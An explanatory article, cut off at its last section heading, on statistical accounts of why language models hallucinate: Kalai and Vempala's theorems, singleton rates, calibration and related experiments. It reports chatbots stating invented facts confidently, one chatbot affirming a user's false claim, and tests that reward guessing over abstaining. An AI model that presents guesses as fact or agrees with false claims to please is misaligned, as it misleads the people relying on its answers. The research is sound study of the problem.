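# Statistical explanations of hallucination in language models and the misconceptions they answer

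## Hallucination and the common beliefs about its cause

Language models are computer programs that generate text one word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models that companies have adapted for conversation. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented book title, a court case that never took place or a wrong date of birth. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes a database by the legal expert Damien Charlotin, who found more than 30 legal decisions in May 2025 alone in cases where lawyers had relied on hallucinated material. Since 2023 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, with several colleagues, have developed a statistical explanation that treats hallucination as ordinary error. On their account, fitting a model to text produces some falsehoods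 even when the text contains none, and tests that count only correct answers then reward the model for guessing.

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" for their paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. A reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked where the user had seen the letters, but none of the chatbots did either.

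OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar example. Asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and for Kalai's birthday, a widely used chatbot gave three different answers to each question, all of them false. The changing answers look more like guesses than stored errors, because a program that had stored one wrong date would tend to repeat it.

### What counts as a hallucination

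A hallucination is a false statement phrased as fact. Unlike a lie, it requires neither a contrary belief nor an intent to deceive. Some philosophers think that even "hallucinate" attributes too much to the machine. Illinois Tech's library guide *hallucinations are inherent to ai* quotes Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argue that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all" and only produce convincing text. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) records a related complaint that a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Some critics therefore prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. "Hallucination" remains the usual term, and the statistical explanation does not depend on the choice of word.

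Spelling mistakes fall outside the definition because they are errors of form, not claims about the world. OpenAI points out that large models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket open, since spelling and brackets, unlike birthdays, follow consistent patterns that a model can learn.

Fiction is not hallucination either. If a user asks for a story about an imaginary surgeon, every sentence about the surgeon is false, but the model is not presenting any of them as fact. A model can still hallucinate when the falsehood comes from the user. Nature's *AI hallucinations can't be stopped* (2025), a news feature, describes a chatbot that was asked to confirm that helium is the lightest and most abundant element in the universe. The chatbot confirmed it, although the right element is hydrogen. The reply was a hallucination because the chatbot asserted the user's false claim as true.

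Long answers are harder to classify because one answer may contain a dozen claims, some of them vague. Kalai and colleagues assume that every plausible response is either valid or an error, and they count any response with at least one falsehood as an error. Their mathematics requires only that such a division exists. Similarly, the theory of image recognition doesn't have to specify how to label photographs that contain both a cat and a dog.

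Everyday usage is much looser. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked university students for examples of hallucination. The replies included incomplete or irrelevant answers, attached files that the chatbot had ignored, and chatbots that gave in to a user who was wrong. Some of these are real faults, but an explanation of why models invent facts need not explain them.

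### How a model comes to answer a question

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

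Here p̂ is the model's probability and w₁ to wₙ are the words in order. In practice the units are "tokens", often pieces of words, but this doesn't affect the argument. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI describes it as containing only positive examples of fluent language.

This stage produces a base model, which works like autocomplete on a phone. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will continue with a date, because a date normally follows such words. It may do so even if Kalai's birthday appears nowhere in the training text.

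Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare the model's responses, and developers train it to give more responses like the preferred ones. In other methods, a second AI system judges the responses, or a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Developers use post-training partly to remove falsehoods that a base model would produce. Kalai and colleagues accept that many such techniques have reduced hallucination substantially, but ask why it persists.

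An assistant can abstain, and a reliable one sometimes should. To abstain is to respond without giving an answer, such as by saying "I don't know" or asking for clarification. On a factual question with a single right answer, a model can therefore be correct, be wrong, or abstain. OpenAI published these figures for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

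| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. The two models have nearly equal accuracy, with o4-mini slightly ahead, but o4-mini's error rate is almost three times as high. The last column shows why a "hallucination rate" means little unless readers know what it is a share of. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to about a quarter of all questions, but to more than half of those it tried to answer.

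### Seven beliefs about hallucination

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, a representative sample of the United States population. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought that it never does. A majority also believed that it at least sometimes makes up things that do not exist. The researchers asked how often mistakes happen and of what kind, but not why. Evidence about supposed causes has to come from the press, executives, and the study by Shoufan and Esmaeil, whose 63 participants were final-year computer engineering students at one university in Abu Dhabi. These students are a poor guide to the whole population, but a misconception that persists among them is unlikely to be rare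 among people without their training.

OpenAI ended its post with five claims that it regards as common misconceptions:

- Better accuracy will eliminate hallucination, because a model that is always right never hallucinates.
- Hallucination is inevitable.
- Avoiding hallucination takes a degree of intelligence that only larger models can reach.
- Hallucination is a mysterious glitch in modern language models.
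- Measuring hallucination takes only one good test.

The belief that hallucination is inevitable has the most visible following. "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate," Amr Awadallah, the chief executive of the AI company Vectara, told The New York Times in May 2025, in an article reprinted as The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The guide from Illinois Tech presents inevitability as settled knowledge. OpenAI's own publications reinforced the belief, even though the company had listed it among the misconceptions. The Star's *Chatbots cannot stop making up fake facts, OpenAI researchers admit* (2025) presented the research as an admission, and heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reported the company's post as stating that hallucinations "cannot be avoided". Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) repeated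 a Computerworld report blaming "fundamental mathematical constraints" that better engineering could not overcome. The research does prove a minimum rate of error, but only under conditions that these reports left out.

People who think of hallucination as a glitch may see it as an ordinary bug or as something mysterious. Some of the students took the first view and blamed an error somewhere in the algorithm. Professionals are also divided. According to Communications of the ACM, some researchers regard hallucination as a bug to fix and others as a feature to accept. The mysterious version appears in the subheading of the New York Times article, "Even the companies don't know why." That line referred to the higher error rates of new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody understands hallucination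 at all.

One common belief is that making models more accurate will cure hallucination, and another is that making them larger will. Axios reported that in 2025 AI companies were trying to reduce hallucination mainly by filling gaps in what their models had learned, for instance by having a model retrieve relevant documents before it answers. This is a sensible way to get more answers right, but expecting it to eliminate hallucination is a misconception. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, holds a view similar to the belief in size. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports his opinion that a solution will require increasing computation, which is what Nvidia's chips provide.

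The belief in one good test probably matters more to people who build and compare models than to the general public. A single authoritative test is appealing because one model's results can vary widely between tests. The New York Times article reported that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on questions about public figures, 51% on the general questions of SimpleQA, and 6.8% when summarising news articles.

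Two more beliefs are common enough to need testing, although OpenAI left them off its list. One is that models hallucinate only because they repeat false training data. A respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues called AI "notoriously inaccurate" because it gets its information from Reddit and other places where anyone can say anything. One of the students thought that people keep repeating a wrong claim until ChatGPT starts to believe it. Other survey respondents trusted AI because its answers come from existing data on the web. Both groups assume that AI repeats its training data, and they disagree only about how good that data is. Students also gave a different explanation, that the model guesses to fill gaps in its training data, which is much closer to the statistical account.

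The other belief is that newer models have nearly solved the problem. In a CNBC interview in February 2026, Huang said that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* rejected this outright, but allowed that Huang may have meant "significantly less". That weaker claim has good support, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But users may still miss the errors that remain. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that people may stop checking once the answers are right often enough.

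### Who made the statistical account

Kalai and Vempala released the first paper as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2024 in the proceedings of a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Its title, *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*, may have contributed to the belief that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem concerned models that had only been pretrained, and it did not account for users' questions or the option to abstain.

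Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang released a second preprint on 4 September 2025, and OpenAI published its post the next day. The preprint extended the argument to what happens after pretraining, claiming that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nature published the peer-reviewed version on 22 April 2026. It includes an experiment from February 2026 in which the researchers told four leading models how a test would score wrong answers and abstentions.

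Vempala works at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The other three authors did the work at OpenAI, which sells the kind of model they were studying and used the same post to advertise the lower hallucination rates of its latest ones. The company has some interest in the conclusion, since the account places part of the blame on public benchmarks, many of which other organisations run. This interest matters less for the proofs, which anyone can check, and the experiments, for which the authors have released the code, than for the claim about how far benchmark scores steer what AI companies build. That claim is a judgement about the industry, and the three OpenAI authors are writing partly about their own employer.

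## Why error-free training text still yields false statements

A language model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones, so bad data is not the whole cause of hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) accepts that false and outdated text contributes to hallucination, but proves that well-fitted models would hallucinate even if their training text were perfect. Kalai and colleagues later gave a more general proof, which compares generating true statements with recognising them. The errors it predicts arise when pretraining works well, which counts against the belief that hallucination is a glitch.

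### Models that never err

True training text does not by itself force a model to err. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that repeats random passages from its training text. A perfect predictor would also avoid falsehoods, because it would give every text the same probability as the source of the training data does, and false texts would have a probability of zero. In the 2025 preprint, the OpenAI researchers and Vempala cite these cases to explain why the claim that error-free training text still yields false statements needs a proof.

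The perfect predictor would need a prohibitive amount of text. The other two models fail at pretraining's task of matching the distribution of text. Developers measure the match with cross-entropy loss. The model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x), and the loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts from the source. A model keeps its loss low by giving high probability to the texts that turn up. If it gives zero probability to a text that does turn up, the loss is infinite. The model that repeats its training text fails in this way when someone writes a true sentence it has not stored. The model that always outputs "I don't know" fails on almost every sentence.

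A good predictor must give some probability to statements it has never seen. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call this property innovation. When all the training text is true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, since every false statement is new to it. Das and Srivastava proved that, conversely, a model that innovates will with high probability also hallucinate. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen.

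Kalai and Vempala illustrate the conflict between predicting text well and generating true statements with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that used the same probabilities to make up sentences of this sort would produce mostly false ones.

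### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues begin with a finite set of plausible texts, which they divide into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The number of texts in each group is |V| and |E|. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors no probability at all. The model's error rate is the total probability that the model gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

The preprint then defines a separate task, is-it-valid classification, in which a program sorts texts into valid ones and errors. Half of the texts are valid and appear in the same proportions as in the training source. The other half are errors, all equally likely. The examples include "Greetings. How can I help?" as a valid text and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error.

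Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, because it gives every text a probability. The classifier labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability that a model would give each error if it generated only errors, all equally often. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of texts in the task that the classifier labels wrongly.

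Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The term δ measures distribution calibration, the agreement between a model and its training text on how much probability falls on the responses the model rates as likely. If T is the set of texts above the cut, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut and the share of real text that does. If both shares are 60%, δ is zero, even if the model's output differs from real text in other ways.

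In a talk about the OpenAI preprint, Vempala said the theorem roughly means that a model unable to distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate. He added that this cannot be quite true, because a model could say "I don't know" every time. The theorem's two subtracted terms account for such cases.

### The proof

The proof splits the texts at the cut and deals with each side separately.

Above the cut, the classifier's only possible mistake is accepting an error. The errors equally share half the weight in the classification task, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model generates each error above the cut with a probability greater than 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

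Let B be the set of texts at or below the cut. The classifier's mistakes in B are the valid texts it rejects. All real text is valid, so the classifier rejects a share p(B) of real text. Valid texts make up half of the classification task, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to err_iiv, and therefore p(B) to twice err_iiv.

The model assigns the same set a probability of p̂(B), which differs from p(B) by exactly δ because B contains everything that T leaves out. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of p̂(B), since B contains at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors, so the model generates errors from below the cut with a probability of at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two sides gives the theorem.

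Real text contains many true statements that a language model cannot distinguish from a larger number of false ones. A calibrated model gives this whole group, true and false together, the same total probability as it has in real text. Because most of the group is false, the model can generate false statements even when its training text contains none.

### Unseen birthdays

Suppose that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. Leaving out leap years, there is one valid date and there are 364 wrong ones. A model with no information spreads its probability evenly, so each date gets 1/365. The cut is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so no date lies above it and the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the wrong dates, which make up half of the task, and wrong about the true date, which makes up the other half. So err_iiv is 1/2. With nothing above the cut, δ is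 0, and the theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364 ≈ 99.725%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.726%, so the bound is almost exact. The example also shows where the factor of 2 comes from, because without any information a classifier is wrong half the time and a generator is wrong nearly all the time.

To see what δ does in a larger example, suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training text covers 600 of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model that only repeats the 600 statements makes no errors. All of its output lies above the cut, but only 60% of real text does, so δ is 0.4. The classifier rejects the other 400 valid statements, so 2 × err_iiv is also 0.4. The two terms cancel, which leaves the bound just below zero, so the theorem does not rule out an error-free model.

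A calibrated model gives 60% of its probability to the 600 statements in its training data and spreads the other 40% evenly over every possible date for the remaining 400 people. The singleton rate, the subject of the next section, provides an estimate of that 40%. For this model, δ is 0, the bound is 39.7%, and the actual error rate is 39.9%. Both models were trained on the same true statements, but only the calibrated model, which matches the source more closely, hallucinates.

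### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A small δ is easy to achieve, and the theorem would matter little if δ were usually large. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero without any knowledge of the language. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of rainy days. A forecaster can do that without being able to predict which days will be rainy.

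Pretraining pushes δ down because a model with a large δ could easily reduce its loss. Take all the texts above the cut, multiply their probabilities by a number s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. With natural logarithms, the loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) × ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s × p̂(T))

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), and its size is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s will lower the loss.

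Suppose a model in the example of 1,000 people gave 90% of its probability to the 600 statements it had seen, instead of 60%. The slope would be 0.3, so the loss would fall as s decreased. Multiplying the probabilities of those statements by one sixth would reduce their share of the total to 60%. This would lower the loss but cause the model to make more false statements, because guesses about people it had never read about would rise from 10% to 40% of its output.

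The argument requires the loss to be an average over all text from the source, including text that the model has not seen. On the training text alone, a model that simply repeated it would have the lowest loss. The argument therefore applies to models that predict new text well, which is the purpose of pretraining. It also requires a model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. This is harder than it looks for a model that writes one word at a time, because to shift probability between groups of whole texts, the model has to adjust the probabilities of its first word according to which group the finished text is likely to fall into.

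*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar condition. It argues that a base model will be well calibrated when it can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even very small ones. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were not, which fits the condition because they could not predict their final answer in advance. The experiments measured confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. They did not measure δ, but they support the general idea that pretraining makes the easy improvements available to it.

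Anyone with access to a model's probabilities could estimate δ by counting how many samples of training text and of generated text lie above the cut, then comparing the counts. This is straightforward for birthdays but harder for free text than Kalai and colleagues suggest by calling it trivial, because the cut depends on the number of plausible errors, which nobody has listed.

The argument undermines the idea that hallucination is a glitch. A glitch is a failure to do what the designers intended, but these errors come from a model that is meeting the goal its designers set for pretraining. Calling hallucination "mysterious" is also too strong, although the theorem gives only a minimum error rate and does not explain why a model produces one wrong date rather than another.

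### Why models learn spelling but not birthdays

The theorem links generation to classification, so researchers can use what they already know about why classifiers fail. A classifier can learn to reject "Greatings" because English spelling is consistent across texts, and after enough examples it can also judge sentences it has never seen. The preprint's list of errors also includes a wrong birthday, 29 August, for a man named Colin Merivale. Nothing in that sentence marks it as wrong, and learning other people's birthdays does not help the classifier detect the error.

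No classifier can be expected to do better than chance on a birthday missing from the training data. Suppose a classifier accepts k of the 365 dates. It has a k/365 chance of accepting the true date, but on average it also accepts the same fraction of the wrong dates. The true date and the wrong dates each make up half of the task, so accepting more dates reduces expected errors on the true date by exactly as much as it increases them on the wrong ones. The expected misclassification rate is therefore 1/2 for any k, including zero.

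OpenAI's post makes the same point with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label millions of photographs as "cat" or "dog", but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was. Adding the true-or-false labels that training text lacks would not help, because a pet's photograph does not reveal its birthday.

The theorem sets only a lower limit on errors, so a low misclassification rate means that a model could avoid spelling mistakes but does not guarantee that it will. Large models do avoid them, but this is an observation and does not follow from the theorem.

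### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of the assumptions are harmless. Treating the set of texts as finite loses very little, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only a finite number of them. Errors are drawn uniformly only to define the classification task. Real models make some errors more often than others, but the inequality holds however the model distributes its errors.

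The choice of which texts count as plausible errors matters much more. Suppose the list of wrong answers to the birthday question also included 36,036 impossible ones, such as "40 March", to which the model gives no probability. The number of errors would rise to 36,400, and the cut would fall to 1/36,400. All 365 real dates would lie above it. The classifier would easily reject the impossible answers, which would now make up most of the errors, and the bound would shrink from 99.7% to about 1%. The model would still be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the theorem would be true but of little use. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving nonsense out of the classification task. They show that the theorem still holds for a model that sometimes generates nonsense, provided the nonsense counts towards its error rate.

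The theorem assumes error-free training text. Real training text contains falsehoods that a model may repeat, so the error rate in practice is likely to be higher. People who blame bad data are therefore partly right, but cleaning the data would not remove the errors that the theorem describes. Guo and Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They concluded that even with perfect data and the best possible training, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to some false statements.

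A calibrated model can still make many errors when the training text includes honest abstentions. Suppose 80% of the replies to birthday questions in the text give a date and the other 20% say "I don't know." For a person whose birthday it has not seen, a calibrated model would abstain 20% of the time and spread the remaining 80% over the dates. Its error rate would be 79.8%, close to the theorem's minimum of 79.5%. The abstentions in the text reflect what the writers did not know, so a model that matches their frequency has not learned to abstain when it lacks the answer itself.

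This last example uses Theorem 2, which extends the result to questions. Each question c has its own valid responses, V_c, and errors, E_c, and abstentions count as valid. The inequality becomes

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any question. The cut is now 1/min|E_c|, and the model's probability for each response depends on the question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so including even one makes the bound useless for the whole set. Applying the theorem to one type of question at a time, such as birthdays, avoids this problem. But δ must then be small for that type alone, which a small δ over all text does not guarantee. Nakkiran and colleagues need a similar assumption, which they consider reasonable when the type makes up a fair-sized part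 of the training text.

Theorem 2 also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and they expect even more errors when it fails, though they do not prove this. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide some relevant evidence in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained small models on artificial biographies that gave each invented person's birth date, birthplace, university and other details. The text contained no contradictions. As soon as the models began to learn these facts, they also began to make confident false predictions about people who did not appear in the text. These predictions were worse than those of a model that assigned probability to each answer according to how common it was.

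Those models were poorly calibrated for unfamiliar people, and the theorem guarantees very little in such cases. If a model puts all of its probability on one wrong birthday, δ is 1 and the bound falls to about zero, yet the model is always wrong. A large δ can therefore mean that a model avoids hallucination, by abstaining or by repeating only its training text, or that it is confidently wrong.

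### Next-word prediction and the transformer

Kalai and Vempala dispute the popular explanation that models hallucinate because they are "just autocomplete", meaning that a model that writes one word at a time can begin a sentence it has no true way to finish. They argue that predicting the next word is statistically no different from predicting whole texts. Word probabilities multiply to give the probability of a text, so a model that minimises its loss word by word also minimises its loss over whole texts. They add that people also produce one word at a time when they speak.

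The proof requires only a probability for each text, so it covers any program that fits a distribution to text, whatever order the program writes in. It does not refer to words or to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. When Kalai and colleagues write in Nature that next-word prediction creates pressure towards hallucination, they are describing the usual way of fitting a model, but the pressure comes from the fitting itself.

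The researchers acknowledge that this independence has a limit, because the equivalence between words and whole texts does not account for computational constraints. A real network may be unable to plan far enough ahead to avoid an opening it cannot finish truthfully, and its design can add other kinds of errors. The theorem's minimum error rate applies to every design, but actual rates may vary greatly between designs.

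Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea with bigram models, much simpler programs that choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 true statements about films, drawn with repeats, each of which listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models still generated false statements, at rates from about 0% to about 50%, depending on how many of the facts appeared only once in the training data. If two films have the same genre but different years, a model can start with the cast and title of one and finish with the year of the other. The result is false even though each pair of adjacent items comes from a true statement.

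Some of these errors occur because the program looks back only one step. Miao and Kearns found that models that looked back further hallucinated less, but hallucination was still linked to facts that appeared only once in the training data. Since the models had no false training data and did not use transformers, neither false data nor a faulty transformer can be necessary for hallucination.

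## Facts that appear only once in the training text

A model cannot learn a birthday that its training text never mentions, so a base model's error rate on birthdays depends partly on how often it has to complete a sentence about someone whose birthday is missing from the text. Nobody can list the missing facts, but statisticians can estimate how often they will come up by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models, and the Nature paper extended their result to questions and abstentions.

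### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times. The birthdays of 100 celebrities appear nine times each, and those of 100 other people appear once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next mention from the same source is of someone new. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the sample size, which here gives 100/1,000, or 10%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Alan Turing.

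We can justify the estimate by removing one of the 1,000 mentions at random and treating it as if it had just arrived. The person it names is new if they appear in none of the other 999 mentions, which is true only of the 100 people mentioned once. The removed mention therefore names someone new 10% of the time, and the next mention from the same source should do so about as often.

The estimate doesn't require knowing how many people the source could have mentioned. Suppose the true number is 10,000, and the 9,900 who are not celebrities share a tenth of all mentions equally. Of these, 9,800 do not appear in the text, so the true missing mass is 9,800/9,900 of 10%, or about 9.9%. The estimate can be less accurate for other small samples. The supplement to the Nature paper gives a bound on the error that holds for any source with 95% probability. The bound is about half a percentage point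 for a million examples and 16 points for a thousand.

The singleton rate applies the same formula to facts. It divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of training examples, not by the number of different facts. Half of the 200 people in the example text appear only once, but the singleton rate is 10%. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction in their example of a text where 20% of "birthday facts" appear exactly once. Their theorem applies only if the 20% is a share of all training examples.

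The number of singletons matters because it indicates how often the model will be asked about people who do not appear in the training text at all. The theorem does not predict errors about the singletons themselves. A model could memorise all 100 people who appear once and answer correctly about each.

### Kalai and Vempala's original theorem

The original theorem concerns a model that generates statements without being asked anything. It assumes that each training document contains at most one statement and that every statement in the training text is true. It covers only arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, and not systematic facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

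Kalai and Vempala also assume regularity, which means that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and the source is expected to produce each one equally often. As in the previous section, a calibrated model gives unseen statements about the same total probability as the source does. If false unseen statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of the model's probability for unseen statements falls on false ones. The total is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates, so the hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate.

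With a probability of at least 99%, for n training documents,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here is a stricter measure than the δ of the previous section. It sorts statements into many groups by the probability the model gives them and compares the model with the source in every group, whereas δ uses a single threshold.

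Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about people's lunches occur exactly once. For a calibrated model trained on a million such posts, the last term in the bound is only 0.7 percentage points. The term before it is negligible because the possible combinations of people, foods, places and dates far outnumber the real lunches. The model would therefore hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements about lunches.

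The same formula fails for birthdays. Each right date has only 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which cancels out any ordinary singleton rate. The later version of the theorem fixes this weakness and also adds questions.

### Adding questions and abstentions

Theorem 3 of the Nature paper assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of equally likely possibilities and independently of the answers to all other questions. Each training example contains a question with either its answer or an abstention. A singleton is now a question that is answered in exactly one example. Abstentions don't count as answers, but they are included in N, the total number of training examples.

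With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The numerator of the second term is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, instead of the 82 points in the original theorem. The third term allows for sampling error.

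If the training text never gives a person's birthday, training would have produced the same model whatever the birthday was. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. As the previous section showed, any classifier has an expected misclassification rate of 1/2 on these questions. The overall misclassification rate is therefore at least half the missing mass, apart from chance variation, and Theorem 2 converts this bound into a minimum error rate.

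The argument applies to models of any size, however cleverly their developers train them. A larger model may remember more of its training text, but it has no advantage over a small one when the text does not contain the answer.

The table shows the theorem's results for birthdays when the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero. The last column comes from the theorem's second part, which gives an upper bound.

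| Training examples | Minimum error rate of any calibrated model | Error rate that some calibrated model will not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no minimum | 61% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The theorem gives no minimum for 1,000 examples because the allowance for bad luck at that size is more than 200 percentage points, so it doesn't show whether models trained on so little text are safe. With these figures, the minimum rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. If the theorem is applied to birthdays alone, N counts only the examples about birthdays, so even a huge training text may contain too few examples of a narrow kind of fact to give a minimum above zero.

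The upper bound is

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues prove it by describing a simple program that achieves it. The program memorises every answer in the training text. For a question that the text does not answer, it abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. This program is perfectly calibrated, and its only errors are wrong guesses about unseen facts. For birthdays it guesses correctly once in 365 times, which accounts for the middle term.

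Because such a program exists, no one can prove a much higher minimum error rate for all calibrated models from the same assumptions. With plenty of examples, calibration forces an error rate of about the singleton rate, but no higher. Real models can do worse, since they may fail to reproduce facts from their training text or mix them up.

### Changing the singleton rate in an experiment

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They copied each true statement a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. They then sampled training sets from the enlarged collection. By changing the distribution's shape, they could make nearly all the facts repeat or nearly all appear once.

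The bigram models' hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. A perfectly calibrated model should hallucinate almost all the time at a singleton rate of 100%. The observed rate of about 50% is still consistent with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration and these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between types of model, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

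Another experiment used two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, transformers that are small and old by current standards. The training text consisted of 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, hometown, college, subject of study, job and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less and learned faster when the rate was low. All four models were already pretrained, so the experiment tests the theorem's setting only indirectly.

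Since the theorem subtracts miscalibration, a model might hallucinate less if it were worse calibrated. Miao and Kearns tried to induce this by repeating some training examples. They trained the smaller T5 model normally for the first two-thirds of training, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They argue that repetition makes the model overconfident about certain facts, so it generates those facts more often and uncertain statements less often.

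The 40% reduction would be of limited help to someone asking a question, because it applies to biographies that the model generated freely, where it can avoid errors by writing about people whose details it has learned well. The researchers also gave the model prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" and checked its most likely answer. On this test the error rate dipped slightly and then settled at about its previous level, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

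The timing of the repetition also mattered, in ways the theorem does not predict. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Early repetition did not change the final hallucination rate in the T5 models, and repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect that GPT-2 and T5 responded differently because their designs process text differently. Poorer calibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theorem guarantees, but the actual rate need not fall.

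Kalai and colleagues write that this study "largely corroborates" their account, but the study is not wholly independent of them. The study's published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

### Do models have to be calibrated to hallucinate?

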